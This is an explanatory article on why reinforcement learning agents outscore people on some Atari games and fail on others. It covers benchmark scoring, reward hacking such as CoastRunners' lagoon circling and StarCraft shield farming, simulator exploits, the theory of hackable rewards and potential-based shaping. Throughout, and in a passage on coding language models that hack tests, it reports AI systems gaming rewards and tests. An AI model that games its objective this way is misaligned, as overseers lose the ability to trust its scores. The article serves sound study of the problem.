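# Why reinforcement learning agents do best on different tasks from people: reward hacking and poor representations

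## Rewards, representations and the human comparison

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have long tested it on video games, partly because games have built-in scores and partly because people play the same games, which makes it easy to compare a program's score with a person's. The same learning program, with the same settings, can score far higher than a person at one game and fail to score a single point at another that people play reasonably well. This section examines why this happens and how much we can infer from a very high score about what the program has learned.

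### Agents, rewards and returns

The program that acts is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*: in a video game, the game itself. At each step the agent observes the environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes is its *policy*. Training changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, the total reward over an episode (one game, from the start to game over), usually with later rewards counted for less. In the notation of Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step t onwards is

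Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Its exact value matters more than one might expect. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Google DeepMind published in 2015 and which set off most of the later work, used γ = 0.99 and made about fifteen decisions per second of play. At that rate a point that arrives half a minute from now counts for roughly a hundredth of a point that arrives at once. With γ = 0.9999 it would still count for about 96 hundredths.

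A computer cannot measure good play directly, so designers train agents on a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for what they want. For Atari 2600 games, the usual test set, the proxy is the change in the score on the screen. DQN and many of its successors clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so that one set of training settings can serve games with very different scoring. In Bowling, this changes the best strategy. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that a run of ten strikes gives a single reward of 300, which is clipped to 1, whereas knocking pins over one at a time gives 1 again and again. Their agent learned to avoid strikes. DQN, which also trained on clipped rewards, scored 42.4 at Bowling, compared with 154.8 for a human player.

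### What the network has to work out from pixels

Earlier game-playing programs often relied on hand-written features, such as the position of the ball, whereas DQN received only the picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes a network with the same architecture as DQN's. Its input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 brightness values. Three layers of filters and one further layer reduce these to 512 numbers. A last, very simple layer uses those numbers to estimate, for each available action, the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

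Those 512 numbers are the network's *representation* of the game, the internal features on which it bases every action. If two screens produce the same numbers, the agent will treat them alike, however different they look to a person.

No one specifies which features the network should form. After each step, the training procedure compares the network's estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next screen, and adjusts the network's roughly 1.5 million parameters to narrow the gap. Over 50 million steps, this carries information about reward back from the moments when points arrive to the moves that led to them. Training tends to go badly when points arrive only after hundreds of correct moves, because there is almost no reward information to carry back. The network forms features because they help to predict reward on the screens it has encountered. The procedure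 does not check whether a person would recognise those features as the point of the game.

People already have relevant knowledge when they start playing the same games. Toromanoff and colleagues note that designers made Atari games for players who know that ladders are for climbing and skulls should be avoided. Their clearest example is River Raid, in which shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while flying over it refuels the plane and lets the player keep playing. The agents they studied did not learn the value of refuelling and ran out of fuel early.

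### The human-normalised score

Raw scores are useless for comparing games, since a perfect game of Pong is worth 21 points and a middling game of Video Pinball tens of thousands. Researchers therefore put each game on a common scale. In Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the public announcement of DQN, the formula is

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random and "human" is the score of a professional games tester. Random play comes out at 0% and the tester at 100%.

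In Breakout, for example, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a bouncing ball, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. The tester beat random play by 30.1 points and DQN beat it by 399.5, so DQN's human-normalised score is 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or about 1,327%.

The denominator is the tester's lead over random play, not the tester's score, so a small lead inflates the percentage. This happens in the game at the top of DQN's results.

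### DQN's uneven results

DQN's designers trained it separately on each of 49 games, using the same algorithm, architecture and settings. The following rows come from its scores, as reprinted by Nair and colleagues.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
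| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,787.6 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,366.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

DQN passed the tester on 23 of the 49 games and stayed below 20% on eight. Neither average describes the agent very well, though the median of 93.5% suggests rough parity with a person and the mean of 241.1% suggests mastery. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout together supply nearly half of the mean, and the median would not change if the agent did even worse on its worst games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) criticizes both averages for hiding when an agent does very well on most games but learns nothing on a few.

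At Video Pinball, the human tester beat random play by only about 1,041 points, some 6%, so an agent that scored two and a half times as much as the tester is rated at 25 times human performance. A later analysis of a trained network found that it got its points largely by nudging the table. Nair and colleagues also ran a second test, because an Atari emulator is deterministic and an agent that always starts from the same position might memorise a good sequence of button presses. They started each agent from 100 positions taken from a human professional's games and let it play for up to half an hour. At Video Pinball, random play now averaged 20,452 points, the human 15,641 and DQN 20,228. Because random play beat the person, the scale made no sense, and they left the game out of their chart. Perhaps more importantly, DQN did no better than random play, so whatever had earned it 42,684 points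 in five minutes from the usual start did not carry over to positions that a person had reached.

Van Hasselt and colleagues report that the same change of starting position cut DQN's median score over all 49 games to 47.5%. The two tests also allow different amounts of time, so the drop does not measure memorisation alone, but it is large enough to suggest that part of DQN's skill depended on familiar situations.

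Some of the unevenness comes from the learning rule. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its return in all 49 games, and in some by a very large amount. Its update rule used the same estimates to pick the best next action and to value it, so an action with an accidentally high estimate tended to be picked and overvalued. They had one copy of the network pick the action and an older copy value it, and kept everything else the same, including the reward and the network's architecture. The median score rose to 114.7%. Road Runner went from 233% to 617% and Double Dunk from 17% to 397%, but Montezuma's Revenge stayed at zero. A low score can therefore result from the learning rule even when the reward is sound and the game is not especially difficult.

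### Passing the human reference on every game

By 2019 the best agents surpassed the human reference on 51 or 52 of a slightly larger set of 57 games. On the other five or six, they often failed to learn at all. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) traces these failures to two difficulties. In Montezuma's Revenge and a few other games, an agent may need hundreds of actions before it sees its first positive reward. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so the agent has to work out which much earlier moves caused the penalties.

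Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Some add a large bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations (an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself) and discount future rewards steeply. Others give the bonus little or no weight and discount future rewards only slightly, with discount factors up to 0.9999. A simple controller tracks which policies have recently earned the highest game scores and uses those more often. Agent57 was the first agent of this kind to exceed the human reference on all 57 games.

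Agent57 needed about 78 billion frames of play to pass the human reference score on all 57 games. Kapturowski and colleagues rebuilt it as an agent called MEME, which did so within 390 million frames, about 200 times fewer. In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) puts Agent57's training at a round 100 billion frames, which he converts to 52.7 years of continuous play. By the same conversion, MEME's 390 million frames equal about 75 days.

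Reinforcement learning agents have been able to play Montezuma's Revenge since 2020, but the difference between games still needs explaining. General-purpose agents did well on the games at the bottom of the list only after researchers had developed methods for those games' particular difficulties, whereas DQN did well on the games at the top with almost no such work.

### How weak the reference is

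All of these results measure agents against the scores of a professional tester. Toromanoff and colleagues call this a beginner's baseline, and collected the human world records to show why. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of the time, had a median of roughly 200% and a mean of roughly 800%.

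The median is a better summary than the mean, because more than four fifths of the mean comes from one game, Video Pinball, where the record is 89,218,328 points and the tester's lead over random play is tiny. Half of the records exceed 4,400%, and a single unusual game can't produce that result.

Measuring DQN against the records, with random play still at zero, changes the ranking of its successes. Video Pinball, previously its best result, falls from 2,539% to 0.03%. Breakout falls to 46%, and Boxing, where the score cannot go above 100, falls to 72%. Pong is at 95%. The agent therefore played Pong and Boxing well by both measures.

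The records are also an imperfect yardstick. They were set by the best of many players, who often played for hours, whereas the DQN scores above come from games of at most five minutes. In a game like Atlantis, where a competent agent never dies, the score depends mostly on how long the game lasts. Toromanoff and colleagues tested the effect of the time limit by removing it for two agents, Rainbow and an improved version of Rainbow that they developed. The median on the world-record scale rose from 2.35% to 2.83% for Rainbow and from 2.61% to 3.13% for the improved version, so time accounts for only a little of the gap. Fan reviewed later, stronger agents and still counted at least 35 of the 57 records unbroken.

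Published figures for the tester's score also differ. For Ms. Pac-Man, Nair and colleagues list a human score of 15,693, while Toromanoff and colleagues list 6,952. Using the lower figure raises DQN's result from 13% to about 31%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the reference may understate what people can do, and treat it as a mark of "reasonable performance". That seems right, because an agent above 100% has outscored one competent person with no special devotion to the game, which is much less than "superhuman" implies.

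A weak human reference can inflate the scores at the top of the table, but it doesn't explain the zero at the bottom, because DQN's raw score in Montezuma's Revenge was also zero. It also can't explain why DQN came close to the maximum score in Pong.

### Three explanations for a high score

An agent that beats a fair human reference by a wide margin may have exploited the reward, learned a poor representation that happens to be good enough for the test, or learned a real skill that people lack. An invented game shows how all three can lead to the same score. A van delivers parcels around a small town, and each delivery is worth one point. Random driving scores 0, the human reference player scores 20, and three different agents each score 200, or 1,000% on the usual scale.

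The game registers a delivery whenever a parcel crosses a customer's doorstep, so the agent that exploits the reward carries one parcel back and forth over the same step until time runs out. It understands the scoring in the sense that it predicts each point correctly, but it delivers only one parcel, and the designer wanted it to deliver more. Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when an agent gets high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

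An agent with a poor representation can still earn its points by making real deliveries. Suppose that in every town used for training, the next customer's house happens to have a red roof. The network learns a feature for red patches but none for the address on the parcel. A red patch is quicker to find than an address, so the agent delivers faster than any person who stops to read. The red roof is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts reward in training but isn't what the task is about. If someone repaints the roofs, the agent drives past its customers, while the human player can still find them by address.

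The skilled agent reads the addresses, holds forty in memory at once and plans a short route through them all. It corrects its steering fifteen times a second and never loses concentration. Repainting the roofs or repairing the doorstep rule does not affect its performance. People score lower because they cannot plan and steer as well.

A real agent may fit under more than one heading. An agent could steer better than any person and still drive only to red roofs, in which case its 200 points would come partly from its steering and partly from the roofs being red.

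## High scores from a reward that measures the wrong thing

A well-known real example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the team assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability.

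The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Its score still averaged about 20% above that of human players, and was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. On the human-normalised scale, its average score would be at least 120%, provided random play scores zero or more, so a table of results would have listed the agent as better than people at racing.

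The exploit depended on the course layout as much as on the scoring rule. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. A designer who read only the rule "points for targets" would have had little reason to expect the exploit.

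### How training separates the score from the purpose

At the start of training the policy is close to random, and almost anything that raises the proxy reward also serves the designer's purpose. A boat that learns to steer hits more targets and gets further along the course. The score and the quality of play rise together, which is good evidence that the proxy works, but only for the behaviour the agent has tried so far.

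The agent may eventually find behaviour that raises its return without furthering the designer's goal. The training procedure compares only returns, so it makes the behaviour with the higher return more frequent. The agent then gathers more experience of that behaviour and gets better at it. Training does not correct this, because the designer's goal is not part of anything the procedure computes.

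An invented version of the boat race shows how lopsided the comparison can be. Suppose that circling pays 30 points every 20 steps for as long as the boat keeps going, while finishing pays a single bonus of 100 at step 100 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

loop: 30 × (0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰ + …) ≈ 135

finish: 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37

An agent that estimates both returns perfectly will circle. After each lap it faces the same choice between the same two returns, so finishing never has the higher return. The designer would have to raise the bonus above about 368 to change that.

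Adjusting the discount factor does not help. At 0.999, the agent gives more weight to distant laps, and the bonus would have to exceed about 1,640. At 0.95, it discounts the finish so heavily that the bonus would have to exceed about 2,830. The threshold is lowest, at about 366, when the discount factor is near 0.989, so a bonus of 100 is never enough. Nothing is wrong with what the agent perceives or predicts, and a better representation of the course would only help it circle more efficiently.

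### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the first formal definition of the problem. Call the reward that captures what the designer wants the *true reward*, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

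J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. If no pair of policies in the set allows this, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If each policy is a fixed list of rooms, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no list with a higher true reward has a lower proxy reward.

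That proviso matters because the harmless proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, for a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Another cleans the attic and the bedroom on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth, for an average of 1.8 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.8 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.8.

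Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. Two such sums are like two tilted planes above the same ground. Unless the planes tilt in exactly the same direction, some step along the ground goes up on one and down on the other. An agent that can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction can take that step, raising one return while lowering the other. Restricting the agent to policies that already score close to the maximum does not prevent this, because small variations are still possible among them.

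The result changes when the set of policies is finite, as it is for policies that never randomise in an environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy in such a set can't be changed by arbitrarily small steps. Skalse and colleagues show that, if at least two policies in the set behave differently, every reward can be paired with another non-trivial reward so that the pair is unhackable and the two don't rank the policies in the same order. Many trained agents output a probability for each action, and these probabilities change smoothly during training, so the earlier, more pessimistic result is probably the relevant one for them.

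It proves less than it may seem to, however, because the definition treats both rewards alike. It therefore counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that hacking is far from guaranteed when a reward is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy that results from training does good or harm. For the randomising robot, the damage is a fifth of a room per day.

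*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. This definition seems closer to what people usually mean by the term, but it requires choosing a base policy.

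The general pattern is older than reinforcement learning. Researchers often call it Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, and usually shorten it to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Shield farming and dungeon camping

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) gives the win rate as the overall goal. A reward for victory alone makes learning prohibitively hard in most battles, so the default reward also gives points for damage and kills. Some enemy units have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare enemies they could have killed, let their shields recover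 and then shoot them again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a battle in which three units that shoot from a distance face five that can fight only at close quarters. After a short period of training, the paper's algorithm, MA-Trace, won almost every time. Then its mean return rose quickly while its win rate fell, and over ten runs the median final win rate was 0%. Its median win rate on the other 13 battles was between 78% and 100%, so it was able to learn how to fight.

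Three other algorithms won 98% to 100% of the time in the same battle. The challenge's designers encourage everyone to train on the default reward, so the exploit was presumably available to those algorithms too, but they either never found it or did not settle on it. COMA also won 0% of the time, but it almost never won in eight of the other battles either. A win rate of zero can therefore mean that an algorithm is farming shields or just playing badly, and a researcher also needs to check the return to tell which.

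NetHack, a dungeon game played in a text terminal, is a less clear example. To win, or "ascend", a player must descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Ascension is too rare to learn from, so researchers usually train agents on the in-game score. Early in the game, according to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), that score comes mainly from killing monsters and descending levels. A 2021 competition ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score, but no entry came close to ascending, so the score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there.

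In *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organisers, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), agree that many teams pursued score at the expense of progress, but their account casts doubt on whether the agents learned to do so. The top three entries overall were hand-coded programs. RAPH, the best entry in the neural-network track, stayed mostly on the first level, but its network had learned only how to fight, and its makers had programmed the exploration by hand. Hambro and colleagues say that staying on the upper levels was intentional. The competition rotated the starting character, monsters on deeper levels quickly kill weak characters such as the Tourist, and a median score rewards keeping the weak ones alive.

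The overall winner, AutoAscend, also waited on the first level, but only until its character reached experience level 8, and then descended rapidly (*Playing NetHack with LLMs*, 2024). So some of the camping was sensible preparation, and at least some of it came from programmers who understood the aim of NetHack but wrote their programs to score well on the measure that decided the prizes.

Camping did not produce superhuman scores either. The winner's median was 5,300 points, whereas human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million. Even for people, score can be a poor measure of success, because some experts try to ascend with as few points as possible. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore reports a measure of progress alongside the score.

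### Why people seldom play this way

OpenAI expected the vast majority of people to try to complete the boat race. It did not report an experiment on this, but the claim is hard to doubt. A person who sees boats on a marked course recognises a race and treats the points as a secondary aim. The agent had only the score to guide it. People would also get bored of repeating the same circle for hours, while an agent receives no penalty for doing so unless the designer adds one.

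If the human players were mostly trying to win the race and hitting targets on the way, they and the agent were in effect doing different tasks, and the game scored both on the agent's task. The agent's 20% lead doesn't show how well people would do if asked to collect as many target points as possible, and some of them would probably find the lagoon too.

People behave like the agent when the score is what matters. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare such agents to a student who copies homework to get the right answers, and Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject the best-qualified applicants to look more selective. The NetHack teams are another example. It seems that people can see the loophole but usually adopt the goal the game suggests, at least until there is a prize for a high score.

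### Do more capable agents hack more?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so small errors in the reward matter more as algorithms improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, the Atari game River Raid and insulin dosing for diabetes. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, varying the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then measured the true reward.

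| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration costs too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes cost too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Harm to health costs too little | No | No |
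| COVID | Political cost is missing | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Movement costs too little | No | No |
| River Raid | Shooting carries a penalty | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a slip road. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars under their control, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road permanently, so their passengers never arrived. The average speed still went up, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake.

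They also examined forms of capability other than size. In the traffic environment, agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the COVID environment, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In River Raid, longer training on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying first raised the true reward and then reduced it.

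A positive correlation between a proxy and the true reward does not rule out hacking. In most of the cases the correlation was positive, often strongly, and hacking still occurred. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing the policies' actions with those of a trusted agent. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

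Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards go wrong. Some of the verdicts also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and they count as failures only because the true reward is cost. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network. In River Raid, larger networks trained on the proxy that penalised shooting flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

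Later results, mostly from language models that write code, are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 0.08 at the end of training, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for models with 7 to 8 billion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, assumes the upward trend. It proposes that designers reduce a complex goal to a simple score that misses parts of it, and that stronger optimisation leads models to exploit those gaps.

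*SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, found that stronger models had smaller hacking gaps, though never zero. This gap is the difference between a program's results on tests the model could see and on tests it could not. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones fell behind on the hidden ones. Part of the gap may reflect a lack of skill at building a sound program rather than hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) found mixed results. Hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems.

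The invented boat race suggests why there may be no single trend. With a finishing bonus of 100, circling is the best policy, so a skilful agent will circle, while an agent too clumsy to time its laps may do better by finishing. If the designer raises the bonus to 400, finishing is worth about 146 and circling about 135. The skilful agent now leaves the lagoon to finish the race, but a weak agent that cannot find its way around the course stays there. Greater capability brings an agent closer to the policy that the proxy rewards most, so whether it helps depends on the proxy.

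### Shaping rewards that cannot pay for a loop

Designers often add *shaping rewards*, which are small rewards for intermediate steps, because the final goal is too distant to learn from. Agents can also learn to collect these rewards in a loop. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a 1998 simulation in which an agent riding a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles to collect the reward and never reached the goal.

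Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might stand for progress along the course. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a higher potential earns points and a move back costs points. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

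[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In a very long episode the first term on the right shrinks to nothing, and in a short one the designer can set the potential of every end state to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total from shaping, so the best policy stays the best. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped and unshaped rewards rank all policies in the same order, which makes them one of the rare pairs that no agent can hack.

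Circling earns nothing overall if the target points are replaced with a potential of 30 inside the lagoon and 0 outside it. The boat earns 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 for entering the lagoon. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 30, which is also 29.7 after one step of discounting, so the two cancel. If it stays longer, it loses 0.3 per step, which makes up for the heavier discount on its later exit. Finishing is still worth 37, so the original bonus of 100 is enough. The same method should stop shield farming. If the potential were minus the enemies' remaining health and shields, agents would lose the points they had earned for damage whenever a shield grew back.

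Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward of a different form may change which policy is best, though rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor does not. Common ad hoc fixes do not have the required form. As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains, rewarding a milestone only once prevents repeated collection but can still change which route earns the most reward, while a bonus on every step can favour agents that delay the end of the episode. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses potential-based shaping so that the extra reward does not become a second source of error.

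However, the guarantee covers only the extra reward and does not correct mistakes in the original one. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as badly designed shaping, but according to OpenAI the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so the targets were closer to being the whole reward. If the designer had added a potential-based reward for progress to that score, staying in the lagoon would still have been the best strategy. The designer would first have had to write a reward for finishing, which is easy enough for a race but much harder for a task whose success no one can define exactly.

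The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which an agent may never reach. If a NetHack agent received a reward for ascending and potential-based shaping for everything else, every policy that never ascended would earn the same total return. The shaping could speed up learning but could not make one losing policy better than another. OpenAI's suggestions for CoastRunners included imitating human players and having people judge the agent's episodes. It thought a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles, although a reward that a network learns from human judgements can also contain errors that an agent can exploit.

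## Published collections of failures, and the software faults they record

CoastRunners is one of many cases that researchers have gathered into published collections. Researchers usually discovered these cases unexpectedly, while training agents for purposes other than studying reward hacking. The collections also include failures that a better reward would not have prevented, because the fault lay in the game or the simulator.

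### How researchers gathered the cases

The first large collection comes from digital evolution, in which programs improve through copying, random variation and selection. A *fitness function* scores each candidate program and the high scorers reproduce, so fitness plays the role of reward in reinforcement learning. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018; journal version 2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The stories cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and the people who ran the experiments told the stories and became co-authors. Two of the collection's four groups contain valid solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled something in nature, so not every story is a failure.

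Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind began a list of specification gaming in April 2018, with 30 cases drawn from existing lists. One of her sources was Alex Irpan, whose 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* describes several examples. Anyone can propose a case through an online form, and Krakovna keeps those that are clearly hacks and not just poor solutions. By April 2020 the list held around 60 cases, according to Krakovna and colleagues. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over instead.

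The newest collection, *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the idea to the rest of machine learning. Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts, representing the work of over 100 researchers. They put out a public call and also approached people who had told them a good story before, for instance at a conference. They count 16 of the accounts as new, though some of these were already partly in print and a researcher has added details. The other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Like the evolution collection, this one includes successes, such as the unexpected moves with which AlphaGo beat a champion at Go.

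### A sound reward in a faulty simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design a controller for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier. A hook on the plane catches a cable, and the controller sets the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The fitness function favoured stops that put little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the program to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that no force had acted on the plane, and awarded a perfect score.

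A policy's expected return depends on the environment's rules as well as the reward, because the rules determine which situations follow from the policy's actions. Training measures the return only under the rules as programmed. In CoastRunners the reward was wrong, whereas Feldt's reward was sensible but his simulator counted an enormous force as zero. Giving more weight to the pilot's comfort would not have helped Feldt, because a force of zero would still have scored as perfectly comfortable. Potential-based shaping would not have helped either, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even if that policy exploits a bug.

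A single simulator can have several such faults, as OpenAI found with a hide-and-seek game it described in 2020. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with blocks, ramps and walls that they could move and lock in place. Hiders got a head start and earned reward for staying hidden, while seekers earned reward for finding them. The first version of the space had no outer boundary, so the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, and the seekers never saw them. OpenAI enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

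The agents then played for a while as the team had hoped, with hiders locking blocks into the entrances of their rooms and seekers using ramps to get over the walls. Later, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move itself and the box together. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to send it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. In both cases the fault was in the simulator and not in the reward, which hiders received for hiding and seekers for seeking.

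The Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, contains at least two bugs of this kind. A team at the University of Freiburg found both in 2018 while training a network with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's parameters and favours those that raise the score. In one case, which turned out to involve a known bug, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but did not take away a life, so the agent could repeat this until the game hit its limit of 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play.

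The other bug was new. If the agent completed the first level of Q*bert with a particular sequence of moves, the game did not go on to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained a huge number of points while hopping about, seemingly aimlessly. The score counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the state-of-the-art score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, an increase that came entirely from the bug. The game's original developers did not know about it, although they had worked on a different version. Decades of human play had apparently not revealed it either, which suggests that an automated search can find bugs that people miss.

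Another case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which agents had also farmed their enemies' shields for points. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping rewards. Rewards were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to win battles. When the researchers watched, they saw that the agents had left the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and fought for them. The team changed the software so that the built-in player no longer stepped in.

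This exploit is harder to detect than shield farming, which lowers the win rate. Here the agents' side was winning, so the win rate would have looked excellent regardless of who was controlling that side.

The line between a faulty reward and a faulty environment is not sharp. Dharna and colleagues classify cases partly by how researchers fixed them. They would have classified the StarCraft case as a faulty reward if the StarCraft team had penalised agents for handing over control. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of environment as part of specifying the task, so they call both kinds specification gaming. The distinction is still useful when repairing a fault, because changing the reward does not remove a bug from the environment.

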